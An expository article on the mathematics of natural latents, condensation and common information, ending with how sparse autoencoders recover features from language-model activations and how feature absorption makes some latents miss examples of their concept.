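Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias mediates exactly. The median of the first batch is almost redundant, because the first batch determines it completely and the second leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits, which Wentworth and Lorell calculated over all 1,001² combinations of head counts. A rough estimate gives a similar figure. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. This has a probability of about 0.06 and leaves about one bit of uncertainty when it happens, for an average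 of about 0.06 bits.

They count the redundancy error twice, conclude that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits, and leave a tighter bound as an exercise. In the inequality above, one of the two redundancy terms is zero, so the bound is 0.058 bits. Calculating the uncertainty directly gives about 0.041 bits, so the theorem is fairly tight here.

The median is still far from being a natural latent, because it accounts for only 0.94 of the about 3.9 bits that the two batches share. The bias rounded to a few binary digits is a better candidate. Each extra digit lets the rounded bias account for more of the shared information, but makes the last digit harder to determine from one batch alone. The best precision balances these two errors.

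How we group the rolls into observations also matters. We can learn little about a die's bias from a single roll, although any 999 rolls out of a thousand give nearly the same estimate. Wentworth and Lorell's error bound also grows with the number of observations. They therefore recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observation and the last 500 as another.

### Redundancy by resampling

Wentworth's 2022 definition of redundant information was more permissive. It included whatever survives repeated resampling, and information can survive if the remaining variables together can restore it, even if no single variable could.

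When variables are repeatedly redrawn from one another, only information carried by a deterministic constraint lasts indefinitely. Suppose we redraw a coin flip based on a written record of it, then redraw the record based on the flip, and so on. If the record is always right, the value never changes. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, each redraw has a 10% chance of changing the value, and after 100 rounds almost no information about the original flip is left.

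Large systems can preserve information for a long time without one because averaging slows the loss, as it did for the copied strings. With 10,000 measurements of a stick, with independent errors of standard deviation σ, the average drifts by only about σ over 10,000 rounds of resampling.

Wentworth used resampling to improve on the Telephone Theorem, which gives a separate summary for each sequence of nested Markov blankets. Given everything that survives resampling, the information between distant layers goes to zero for every such sequence, so one summary works for all directions, though it may be long. The argument is a sketch for infinitely large networks. In a finite network where every combination of values is possible, resampling eventually erases everything. Wentworth left the order of the limits for mathematicians to work out.

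### Common information

The coin and its unreliable record are two fair bits that agree 90% of the time. In the 1970s, information theorists proposed two measures of what such a pair has in common. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) matches these measures to the two conditions for a natural latent.

Gács and Körner's measure (1973) is the entropy of the largest variable that each observer can compute with certainty from one observation. To find it, we link a value of X₁ to a value of X₂ whenever the two can occur together. The observers must always get the same answer, so the variable must have the same value at both ends of a link. It can therefore depend only on which connected group of values the pair belongs to. If the two bits sometimes disagree, all four combinations are possible, so there is only one group and the variable is constant. The measure is then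 zero, however rare the disagreements are.

Wyner's measure (1975) is the smallest amount of information about the pair that an exact mediator can carry. For the two bits, the best mediator is a third fair bit W, of which X₁ and X₂ are independent noisy copies. If each copy is wrong with probability a, they disagree with probability 2a(1 − a). Setting this to 0.1 gives a ≈ 0.053, so W carries 0.873 bits about the pair.

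| How often the bits agree | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 99.5% | 0 | 0.955 bits | 0.995 bits |
| 90% | 0 | 0.531 bits | 0.873 bits |

The mutual information always lies between the other two measures, because a redundant variable can contain at most the information the observations share, and a mediator must contain at least that much. *Mutual Information Bounds for Lossy Common Information* (de Andrade, 2025) extends this ordering to cases where the observers need only approximate copies of the data.

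An exact natural latent exists only if all three measures are equal. When the observers agree on 90% of flips, the measures are 0, 0.531 and 0.873 bits, so no exact latent exists. Even an error rate of one in 200 flips rules one out. Since nearly every real measurement has some noise, the theory can only be useful for approximate natural latents.

### How small the errors can be

Approximate latents need a weaker form of redundancy, because an exact mediator such as W may contain noise that neither observation reveals. We can measure the redundancy error with I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) instead of H(Λ | X₁). This is the information X₂ adds about Λ once X₁ is known. For W, this error is 0.171 bits whichever observation comes first.

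*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) derives an identity that holds for every latent and every pair of observations:

I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ).

The left side is the total redundancy error, and the last term is the mediation error. If the mediation error is zero, the total redundancy error is the information in Λ minus the mutual information between the observations. It is therefore at least Wyner's measure minus that mutual information. For the two bits, this lower bound is 0.873 − 0.531 = 0.342 bits, twice the 0.171 above.

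For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the redundancy error of the best exact mediator is ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits for each variable. This error increases as the variables become more alike and approaches half a bit as ρ approaches 1. At ρ = 1 it drops to zero, because the variables are identical and either one is an exact natural latent.

The same half bit appears in the coin example. After someone has seen one batch of flips, a second batch of the same size halves the variance of their estimate of the bias. This gives them ½ log₂ 2, or half a bit, of information about the bias, however large the batches are. The bias therefore never becomes an exact natural latent in the absolute sense. But larger batches share more information, so the half bit becomes a smaller fraction of what they share.

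Leaving a little unexplained makes the latent much easier to recover. At ρ = 0.8, the observations share 0.74 bits, and recovering an exact mediator from either one has an error of 0.42 bits. If the latent leaves 0.05 bits unexplained, each recovery error falls to 0.26 bits. The best compromise makes the unexplained amount and the two recovery errors equal, at about 0.16 bits each. As ρ approaches 1, these equal errors rise to about 0.21 bits, and no latent for a nearly identical Gaussian pair can have all three below that.

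### A tiny mixture can change the natural latent

The translation theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probabilities. Wentworth (2024), in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, describes what can happen if they don't. His example involves two hypotheses about a channel that takes a million random bits, X₁, and outputs another million, X₂.

- Under P₀, the channel works and X₂ = X₁. The whole message is an exact natural latent.
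- Under Q₀, the channel is broken and X₂ is random and independent of X₁. A constant, which contains no information, is an exact natural latent.

Alice is almost sure that the channel works, and Bob is almost sure that it is broken. Each gives the other hypothesis a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰:

P = (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰)P₀ + 2⁻⁵⁰Q₀,

Q = 2⁻⁵⁰P₀ + (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰)Q₀.

The usual measure of the difference between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q), the average number of bits of evidence for P over Q in data drawn from P. Here P is Alice's distribution and Q is Bob's. If a message gets through, Alice's probability for that outcome is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ and Bob's is 2⁵⁰ times smaller, so D(P‖Q) is about 50 bits. If the output is unrelated to the input, Bob's probability is about 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ and Alice's is 2⁵⁰ times smaller, so D(Q‖P) is also about 50 bits, which is very little for a system of two million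 bits.

Both observers have natural latents with very small errors. Alice's latent is X₁, which mediates exactly. It can be recovered from X₂ except with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so its redundancy error is about 2⁻⁵⁰ × 10⁶ bits, or a billionth of a bit. Bob's latent is the constant, which is perfectly redundant and has a mediation error of about a billionth of a bit. Yet Alice's latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none. With a message of N bits and a mixing probability of 2⁻ᴹ, the latents' errors are about N/2ᴹ bits and the divergence is about M bits, so increasing M shrinks the errors exponentially while the divergence grows only linearly.

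The two observers' predictions are similar in the sense that little evidence separates them, even though Alice expects the output to match the input and Bob thinks this practically impossible. If the channel works, each matching bit doubles Bob's odds that it works, and after 60 bits out of a million he is 99.9% sure.

In a variant of the example, Bob is certain the channel is broken, while Alice gives it one chance in a thousand of working. Their predictions are then close in the ordinary sense too, since their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.001. Bob's natural latent is still empty. Alice can use a latent that contains the message if it gets through and is blank otherwise. This latent carries 1,000 bits on average, and its errors are only about 0.01 bits. But it is blank in 999 cases out of 1,000, so the average makes the disagreement look larger than it usually is.

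### Whether the counterexample matters in practice

Several commenters on *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* doubted that the result was a defect. One pointed out that a small amount of evidence often should change how people divide up a system. For example, a clever experiment can decide between two theories of the brain with a result that may take only a few bits to state. Another compared the example in the post to a phase change, where a small cause is expected to have a large effect, but would be more comfortable if such cases were rare.

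A third reader was more worried, because natural latents were partly meant to pin down which concept a person or an AI system is referring to. In this example, Alice and Bob can point to the same X₁ and X₂ and still end up with different latents. The reply was that Alice and Bob have very different beliefs about the world, and that training two systems on somewhat different data probably wouldn't produce this kind of disagreement. The example can't settle whether it would, because that depends on what real training data are like.

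Another suggestion was that a sensible observer would look for a separate latent for each part of the mixture, rather than one for the whole. People with two incompatible theories usually keep a separate set of concepts and a probability for each. Alice and Bob would then have the same two latents, the message and the constant, and would disagree only about which one applies. This seems the most natural solution when the mixture has a few recognisable parts.

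Wentworth considered other remedies, including a different measure of closeness, but he wants to keep the Kullback–Leibler divergence because it connects to thermodynamics. Another remedy is to construct the latent by resampling both observations. Bob's latent is then usually random noise but has a tiny chance of containing X₁ or X₂, and Alice's has a tiny chance of containing noise where the message should be. The latents still differ by about a million bits, but for each value of the latent, the two observers' predictions about the data differ by only about 100 bits on average. He later proved a general bound for such latents but called it mediocre because it grows with the number of variables.

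A third remedy is to require that a latent remain approximately natural when we change the weights of the mixture. It is then approximately natural under each component as well. But one bad component can make this requirement impossible to meet. If a bank averages several models of share prices and one of them produces random numbers, no latent that explains the market will remain approximately natural under every weighting.

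The main gap, still open in 2025, is that the translation theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy but not in the agreement between the observers. Wentworth and Lorell note this in the discussion of their paper and mention partial ways around it.

### Stochastic and deterministic latents

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent *stochastic* if it satisfies the weaker form of redundancy and *deterministic* if each observation nearly determines it. Every deterministic natural latent is also stochastic. A stochastic one need not be deterministic, because adding independent random digits to it doesn't change its errors, but those digits can't be recovered from the data.

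One reader's example uses temperature, which affects whether a mirror fogs up and whether someone has goosebumps. Suppose either observation reveals nearly everything the other would about the temperature. Neither gives the exact temperature, so temperature is only a stochastic latent. But if fog and goosebumps appear at about the same threshold, then "above or below the threshold" is a deterministic latent.

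Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever there is a stochastic natural latent with error ε, there is also a deterministic one with about the same error. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof and suggested that an error of 2ε or 3ε would be good enough. In May, *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* (2025) offered another $500 for determining whether a largest redundant variable that is nearly deterministic always exists. A good enough answer would also have settled the first conjecture.

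They announced their own proof that August, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025). It had three main steps.

1. Replace Λ with a new draw from its distribution given X₂. X₁ then adds nothing about the new latent for someone who knows X₂, so one redundancy condition holds exactly. The other errors should grow only by a limited factor.
2. Among the latents that are at least as good on all three errors, choose one where reducing any error would increase another.
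3. For such a latent, any two values that can occur with the same X₂ give the same probabilities for X₁. Merging these values costs nothing, and X₂ determines the merged latent completely.

The total error would have been at most about nine times the original, but the first step depended on an incorrect theorem from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy Approximately* (2025).

In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen describe finding the mistake after about 20 hours of working through the proof. With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples until the error after resampling could be larger than the original error by any factor. Wentworth and Lorell at first thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. The flaw did not affect the translation theorem, because that theorem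 assumes deterministic redundancy from the start.

Harwood and Gillen also looked for counterexamples to the conjecture itself. For two fair bits, the largest ratio they found of the best deterministic total error to the best stochastic total error was about 1.82. Searches over variables with three values gave about 1.79.

The bits that agree 90% of the time show how such a ratio arises. A constant latent has an error of 0.531 bits because it explains none of the correlation between the bits. A copy of X₁ has an error of 0.469 bits, the uncertainty about X₁ after seeing X₂. W has a lower total error than either, at 0.342 bits. Harwood and Gillen hoped to prove the conjecture by showing that no stochastic latent can be much better than the best of these constants and copies. A reader found an obstacle in the case of two strings of 2k random bits that have the same first half and independent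 second halves. The first half is an exact natural latent, while the constant and both copies have errors of k bits.

### The proof of August 2026

In August 2026, after about a month of work with language models, Lorell had a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The theorem concerns any two observations with finitely many possible values. There is always a deterministic latent for which

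total deterministic error ≤ 1,771 × total stochastic error of any latent.

The constant is the same for every distribution, no matter how many values the observations can take. Lorell didn't publish a prose version, and he said the argument was not fit for people to read.

Readers raised the concern that a machine-checked proof can still prove the wrong statement. One of them had already written a formal version of the conjecture independently, without using AI. He connected Lorell's proof to it with a little extra code and checked the result with a stricter tool. This makes a mistake in the statement unlikely.

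Readers soon lowered the constant to 698 and then to 96. It can't go much below 2, since one reader reported a distribution that requires at least 1.948. Lorell expects the final value to be between 2 and 5. Another reader posted a Lean proof for any number of observations, with a constant that depends on how many there are.

The theorem bounds only the sum of the errors. A counterexample that a reader obtained from Claude Opus 5 shows that there isn't always a deterministic latent that explains at least as much as the stochastic one and is nearly as redundant. It again uses two fair bits, which agree 90% of the time. The stochastic latent copies X₁ with probability 0.01 and is blank otherwise, so it explains 1% of the shared information with a redundancy error of 0.0047 bits. A constant latent explains nothing, and any other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits,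 100 times as much. This ratio grows without limit as the probability of copying approaches zero.

The theorem's current constant, 96, is also too large for examples like Carol's coin. The bias has a redundancy error of half a bit from each batch, so its total stochastic error is one bit. The theorem therefore guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 96 bits, but a latent that always takes the same value has an error of 3.9 bits. To guarantee a deterministic latent with a total error below 0.1 bits, the stochastic latent's error would have to be below about 0.001 bits.

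## Many questions about one body of data: condensation

A natural latent describes what one fixed group of observations has in common, but different groups of regions in the world share different things. Among 1,000 regions there are 499,500 pairs, so a separate summary for each pair would store anything that all the regions share, such as air pressure, 499,500 times. Larger groups share information too, and 1,000 regions can form about 10³⁰¹ groups.

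We could instead compress everything into a single file. Claude Shannon proved that the file's average length can't be below the entropy of the data, and a method called arithmetic coding gets very close to this limit. But arithmetic coding mixes facts about different regions together, so a reader who wants one fact usually has to decompress the whole file.

Sam Eisenstat looks for an arrangement between these extremes in his theory of condensation, published in 2025. His recorded talk *Concepts, information, and objectivity* (Eisenstat, 2026) starts from the observation that people can learn language from one another and that different neural networks learn partly matching representations. He asks what about the world and about representations makes this possible.

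### Notebooks and tags

In *Condensation*, a review of the theory, Abram Demski (2025) imagines an information desk where clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer. A visitor asks one or more questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with at least one of them. The goal is to minimize the total amount of text fetched, without counting storage or the clerk's thinking.

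In the mathematical version, the answers are random variables X₁, …, Xₙ, called the *given variables*. The contents of the notebooks are latent variables Λ_S, where S is the set of givens that the latent contributes to (its tags). All the latents that contribute to a given must together determine it exactly. For a question about a set A of givens, the *simple score* is

Σ H(Λ_S), over every S that has a member in common with A.

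This formula scores each notebook as if the clerk had to understand it on its own. But if a notebook on differential equations has every tag that the one on fluid mechanics has, the clerk never fetches the fluid mechanics notebook without it. The fluid mechanics notebook can then leave out anything explained in the other. The *conditioned score* allows for this by replacing H(Λ_S) with the entropy of Λ_S given all the latents whose tags include S and at least one more.

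Both scores are at least H(X_A), the entropy of the answers. If the conditioned score equals H(X_A) for every A, Eisenstat calls the arrangement a *perfect condensation*.

### Ten lunch orders

Suppose ten colleagues go to lunch together at one of four restaurants, which they pick at random. Each restaurant serves two dishes that the others don't have, and each person tosses a coin to decide between them. Specifying the restaurant takes 2 bits and each person's choice takes 1 bit, so the orders of k people have an entropy of k + 2 bits.

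The table gives the number of bits a clerk has to read under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | One person's order | Two people's orders | All ten orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant in one notebook with every tag, choices in personal notebooks | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Full orders in personal notebooks | 3 | 6 | 30 |
| Everything in one notebook with every tag | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Restaurant in a separate notebook for each pair, choices in personal notebooks | 19 | 36 | 100 |

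Only the arrangement with one restaurant notebook always takes exactly k + 2 bits, so it is perfect. The arrangement with notebooks for pairs is the worst. Each person belongs to nine pairs, so even a question about one order makes the clerk read the restaurant's name nine times.

The tags matter as much as the contents. If the restaurant notebook lacks the tenth person's tag, that person's own notebook has to contain the full order, which takes 3 bits. Every question about the tenth person together with anyone else then takes 2 more bits than necessary to answer.

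The column for one person also shows why visitors must be able to ask several questions at once. If they asked about only one order, full orders in personal notebooks would work equally well, and recording the restaurant separately would be unnecessary.

### Why two good arrangements agree

Eisenstat's main result, the objectivity theorem, limits how much two good condensations of the same givens can differ. In the perfect case, the argument relies on two facts. First, each given determines every latent that contributes to it. The latents a clerk reads for X₁ determine X₁, and in a perfect condensation they have no more entropy than X₁, so X₁ must also determine them. In the lunch example, any single order reveals the restaurant. Second, the latents tagged X₁ are independent of those tagged X₂, conditional on the latents with both tags.

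Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation. Let L be all of Alice's latents whose tags include X₁, X₂ and X₃.

1. Bob's latents tagged X₁ determine X₁, and X₁ determines L. His latents tagged X₂ also determine L, by the same reasoning.
2. These two groups of Bob's latents are independent given the latents they have in common. Since L can be computed from either group, the common latents must determine it. This is the argument about the pipe from the previous section.
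3. Repeating the step with X₃ shows that Bob's latents tagged X₁, X₂ and X₃ determine L.

The same argument works with Alice and Bob exchanged, and for any set of tags. So for each set of tags, the latents that have at least those tags contain the same information in both condensations.

Individual latents can still differ. Alice's personal notebooks might record whether someone chose the first dish on the menu, and Bob's whether they chose the cheaper one. If the cheaper dish comes first in only two of the four restaurants, each record determines the other only when combined with the name of the restaurant.

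### Almost perfect condensation

Perfect condensation is a very strong requirement, because each observation alone has to reveal every latent behind it. Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) relaxes this to *almost perfect condensation*, in which a latent only has to be nearly recoverable from a large enough number of the givens it contributes to, together with any latents that have all its tags and more. The independence between groups of latents can also be approximate. The number of latents has to be limited, because each repetition of the second step above adds a small error.

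How closely two such condensations agree depends on whether they are *well-separated*, which roughly means that no two latents contribute to nearly the same givens. If both are well-separated, their latents should match one to one. If only one is, each of its latents should match a group of latents in the other. If neither is, each latent in one is still nearly determined by a small number of latents in the other. Eisenstat says theorems like these can be proved, but he describes the results informally and notes that the definition has no good reference yet.

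His main example uses biased dice drawn from a bag. Suppose there are 20 dice, each equally likely to be one of 16 clearly different types, so specifying a die's type takes 4 bits. We throw every pair of dice 100 times and record only the sums. This gives 19,000 sums, and each die contributes to 1,900 of them. The latents are the types of the dice, plus a separate latent for the randomness in each throw. One sum gives little information about either die, but a die's 1,900 sums should almost certainly identify its type, even if we discard many of them.

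The clerk has to read the types of two dice, which take 8 bits, to learn the sum of a single throw, whose entropy is at most 3.5 bits. For a question about all 19,000 throws, the clerk reads almost exactly as many bits as the answer's entropy. Almost perfect condensation therefore doesn't guarantee a good score for small questions. Eisenstat lists the connection between these conditions and compression as still to be worked out.

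### Comparison with natural latents

With two givens, the two theories nearly coincide. Suppose a notebook with both tags contains Λ, and the personal notebooks contain X₁ and X₂. A question about X₁ then has a conditioned score of

H(Λ) + H(X₁ | Λ) = H(X₁) + H(Λ | X₁).

The excess over H(X₁) is the redundancy error. For a question about both givens, the excess is the mediation error, I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), plus H(Λ | X₁, X₂), which is no larger than either redundancy error. So Λ is approximately a natural latent if and only if every question takes only slightly more bits to answer than its entropy.

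Carol's coin shows the trade-off. If the shared notebook contains the median of her first batch, a question about the second batch takes 0.058 bits more than necessary. A question about both batches takes about 3 bits more than necessary, compared with 3.9 if the batches share no notebook.

The theories differ when there are more givens. In Filan's house with two antennas, suppose the three givens are the pair of signals inside the house, what a receiver on one side picks up, and what a receiver on the other side picks up. The receivers have nothing in common, so only a constant can be recovered from each of the three givens. A constant doesn't explain why the house predicts either receiver, so there is no natural latent for all three. But there is a perfect condensation, in which one notebook contains *The Simpsons* and has tags for the house and the first receiver, and another contains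 the heart rates and has tags for the house and the second. Someone interested in one receiver needs to read only one of these notebooks.

Condensation also keeps the noise, in latents with a single tag. These hold whatever is peculiar to one given variable, such as a colleague's choice of dish. Demski believes that natural latents exclude such details. A short summary sent to a distant region can omit the single-tag latents.

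Like natural latents, good condensations don't always exist. One example is two coin flips and a third bit that records whether they differ, as in the process used earlier to test transformers. Any two of these bits are independent but determine the third, so the three together have an entropy of 2 bits. With one notebook per bit, answering a question about all three requires reading 3 bits. With both flips in a single notebook, it requires reading only 2, but so does answering a question about one bit, whose entropy is 1. Demski traces such failures to negative interaction information, which here means that learning one bit makes the other two dependent.

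Like the translation theorem for natural latents, the objectivity theorem requires Alice and Bob to divide up the data in the same way beforehand, here by choosing the same givens. According to Demski, Eisenstat avoids calling the givens "observables" because splitting observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. Givens can be concepts that people already have, and Demski prefers to think of them as questions of interest. Treating them as questions makes the assumption easier to satisfy in some cases, since two people can agree on what to ask without using the same instruments. But the theorem doesn't cover people who start with different questions.

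Demski reports that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective, because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat wants to explain what different agents have in common without assuming this. Demski points out that the mathematics doesn't yet reflect this difference, since it gives conditions under which one set of latents is correct, up to changes that preserve the information.

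### Which questions, and how often

In a perfect condensation, it doesn't matter how often visitors ask each question, because they already read as little as possible to answer any of them. The frequencies do matter when a perfect condensation is impossible. For the two coin flips and the third bit, separate notebooks are better if visitors mostly ask about one bit at a time, and a single notebook is better if they mostly ask about all three.

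Demski accepts a related objection to the rules of the information desk. The results depend on visitors asking several questions at once and on clerks fetching every notebook with a matching tag, and he finds these assumptions hard to justify except by the theorems they lead to. A request for the capitals of France and Germany could just as well be treated as one complicated question. If the clerk could choose which notebooks to fetch, the most efficient system would store a separately compressed answer for every possible question, and no notebook would be shared between questions.

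He suggests penalizing storage as well as retrieval. If only storage is penalized, everything goes into one compressed file, and if only retrieval is penalized, each answer gets its own. Penalizing both would favor storing shared information once, as condensation does. This seems a more realistic account of why a brain or a computer would need shared concepts, but nobody has yet shown that the objectivity theorem still holds with this change.

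### Computation and fractions of a bit

The scores can be used to compare two arrangements, but they don't provide a method for finding a good one. With 20 givens there are more than a million possible sets of tags, and each set could have a notebook with any contents. Condensation ignores how much computation is needed, which Demski considers a weakness in it as a model of thinking, though one that many other models of rationality share. In the comments on Demski's review, someone argued that the theory gives at least some evidence that different minds would organise the same problem in similar ways, since it proves this under certain conditions. A reader asked in reply how strong this evidence was, and complained that mathematical theories for AI alignment tend to rest on questionable assumptions and ignore computation.

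The scores are also harder to achieve than Shannon's limit for compression. Jeremy Gillen's *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* replaces random variables with strings of symbols. A main program reads from a list of strings to reproduce the data, and each question is scored by the total length of the strings it needs, where lower is better. For a picture of two red squares on a black background, the strings might describe red squares in general, the details of each one, and how to combine them. A single red pixel needs as many strings as the whole square it belongs to, so the pixel scores poorly and the square scores well.

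Gillen's version fails on a random sequence in which 70% of the bits are ones. Each bit has an entropy of 0.88 bits, so 1,000 of them compress to about 880. The natural condensation has one string that records the 70% and another for each bit of the sequence. But no string can be shorter than one bit, so the separate strings need 1,000 bits and recording the 70% saves nothing. Grouping the bits would allow compression, but it would worsen the scores for questions about a single bit.

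Gillen attributes a possible fix, which may be unfinished, to Eisenstat. The main string would assign probabilities to the contents of the other strings, and each string would be measured by the negative logarithm of its probability instead of by its length. A one would then count as 0.51 bits and a zero as 1.74, for an average of 0.88 bits per digit.

### The shortage of natural examples

Demski thinks the best way to check the theory is to work through examples and see whether the latents with the best scores are also the ones people find meaningful. Eisenstat's original paper does this for some cases, but Demski says many more are needed. In 2026 Eisenstat was still asking for examples less artificial than his dice.

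Eisenstat explains why the definition can fail for a picture of a tree. One latent might give the tree's rough shape and another the details of a branch. To keep the two apart, we should be able to recover the rough shape without any pixels from the branch. But if the branch is a large part of the tree, we can't tell the tree's shape without looking at the branch. The definition therefore works only when the tree is much larger than the branch. Counting pixels can also mislead, because we learn less about a shape from 100 neighbouring pixels than from 100 scattered ones. Eisenstat suggests accounting for the positions of the observations, but he doubts that this will be enough for many natural scenes.

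A random walk is a simpler case of the same problem. Suppose someone takes 1,024 random steps left or right, and the givens are their positions after each step. One person might take the position at step 512 as the latent for the whole walk, then the positions at steps 256 and 768 as the latents for its halves, and so on. Given the position at a cut, the walk before it and the walk after it are independent. But another person could start by cutting at step 500. The position there typically varies by about 22 steps, and the positions at steps 496 and 504, which are both cuts in the first arrangement, predict it to within about 1.4. So a few latents from one arrangement nearly determine each latent in the other, without any one-to-one match. Eisenstat asks whether anything stronger is possible, and whether the same analysis could compare two ways of coarse-graining an Ising model near its critical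 temperature.

Trained neural networks could provide less artificial tests. Demski proposes treating a network's internal activations as the givens and condensing them into features that people can interpret.

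## Trained networks: what feature dictionaries capture and miss

Anyone who wants to condense a network's activations into readable features has to guess how the network stores them. The usual guess is the *linear representation hypothesis*, on which each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. At a layer with 2,304 activations, a direction is a list of 2,304 weights, and the size of the activations along it shows how strongly the concept is present. The activations x for a word in a French contract might then be a "French" direction plus a "law" direction and a few more:

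x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

The f's are the directions of all the concepts the network can represent, and most of the a's are zero.

Only 2,304 directions in such a space can be perpendicular to one another, but many more can be nearly perpendicular. Two random directions typically overlap by about 0.02, where 1 means they coincide. A network can therefore represent more concepts than it has activations, as long as few of them occur together. Researchers call this *superposition*. Each concept interferes slightly with the others, as overlapping keys do in linear attention.

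### Why concepts might add up

Wentworth suspects that directions work well because good summaries are additive. The energy of a large gas is nearly the sum of the energies of its parts, and he expects summaries of other large systems to behave similarly. If separated chunks of a system are independent given a summary, their log-probabilities add, as they did for repeated measurements, so a sufficient statistic is a sum over chunks. This argument ignores the few variables in the gaps between chunks. Wentworth calls the approximation very loose and says the mathematics is not ready.

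For example, suppose each sentence in a document is twice as likely to appear in a medical document as in a legal one. Ten such sentences multiply the odds that the document is medical by 1,024, and they add ten times as much to the logarithm of the odds as one sentence does. A network could keep this running total by adding the same small vector to its activations for each sentence.

This explains why evidence about one quantity might accumulate along one direction, but not why unrelated concepts, such as "French" and "law", should each have their own direction in the same activations. It also doesn't cover every linear representation researchers have found. For example, the belief states in Shai and colleagues' transformers were a linear function of the activations, although beliefs, unlike log-odds, don't update by addition as evidence arrives.

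### How a sparse autoencoder works

Nobody has a list of a network's directions, so researchers try to find them from samples of activations. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard design. An encoder turns the activations x into a longer list z, and a decoder uses z to produce an approximation x̂:

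z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of z are the latents, and each column of W_dec is the dictionary direction for one latent. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|.

Minimizing the squared error makes the reconstruction accurate, and the penalty keeps most latents at zero. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Designers usually fix the length of each dictionary direction at 1, since training could otherwise lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the latents. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents.

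For Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, Korznikov and colleagues used dictionaries of 73,728 directions, or 32 for each dimension of the model's activations. They allowed between 80 and 320 directions to be active at once.

### Reconstruction is a different goal

Suppose a concept is present with strength a, along a dictionary direction perpendicular to the others in use. Setting its latent to z gives a loss of (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. Leaving the latent off gives a loss of a². It is therefore best to record the concept only if a is greater than λ/2, regardless of how later layers use it. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the penalty as a competition in which a feature's magnitude must be justified by better reconstruction.

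A detail can get a place in the dictionary without affecting anything distant, just as a strong local vibration comes first in principal component analysis. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the reconstruction term in the loss is directly tied to the network's behaviour. Even that link is loose, because squared error weights all activations equally.

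Missing a rare concept also adds little to the average error. To measure the effect, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. The most common direction appeared in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and sparsity. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them common. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each sample, recovered 43%.

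When all 3,200 directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. A variant that fixes only the average number of active latents across a batch recovered just 3, yet it explained about 67% of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right directions.

The artificial space was crowded, though. Two random directions in 100 dimensions overlap by about 0.1, so 20 random directions together produce interference of about √20 × 0.1 = 0.45 on a concept of strength 1. In Gemma, 160 random directions would produce about 0.26. Korznikov and colleagues argue that recovery would be harder in a real network because of correlations between concepts, which their test left out. But the larger space should make recovery easier.

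### Splitting and absorption

A latent can also miss examples of its concept when the concept belongs to a hierarchy. The word "short" always starts with S, so a readable dictionary would have one latent for "starts with S" and another for "short", and both would be active on this word. If each has strength 1 and their directions are perpendicular, the penalty is 2λ. Alternatively, the "short" latent could point along the sum of the two directions, and the "starts with S" latent could stay off for this word. The sum has length √2, so the penalty falls to 1.41λ with an equally good reconstruction. Training therefore favours the second dictionary, even though its "starts with S" latent misses a word that starts with S.

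In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) called this *feature absorption* and produced it with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When the researchers changed the data so that one feature occurred only with another, the autoencoder merged the two features' directions in one latent and switched off the latent for the more general feature whenever the more specific one was present.

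They then found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. One latent identified words starting with S quite well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). But it stayed off for "short", while a latent specific to that word came on. The specific latent's direction overlapped with the "starts with S" direction about a fifth as much as the first latent's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much. Deleting the specific latent affected the network's spelling of "short" far more than deleting any other latent did. After the researchers removed its "starts with S" component, deleting the rest had no significant effect.

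Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that others had released. Changing the dictionary's size or sparsity reduced absorption but did not remove it. Anyone who monitors a network through a single latent therefore risks relying on one that works on every example they check but fails on others.

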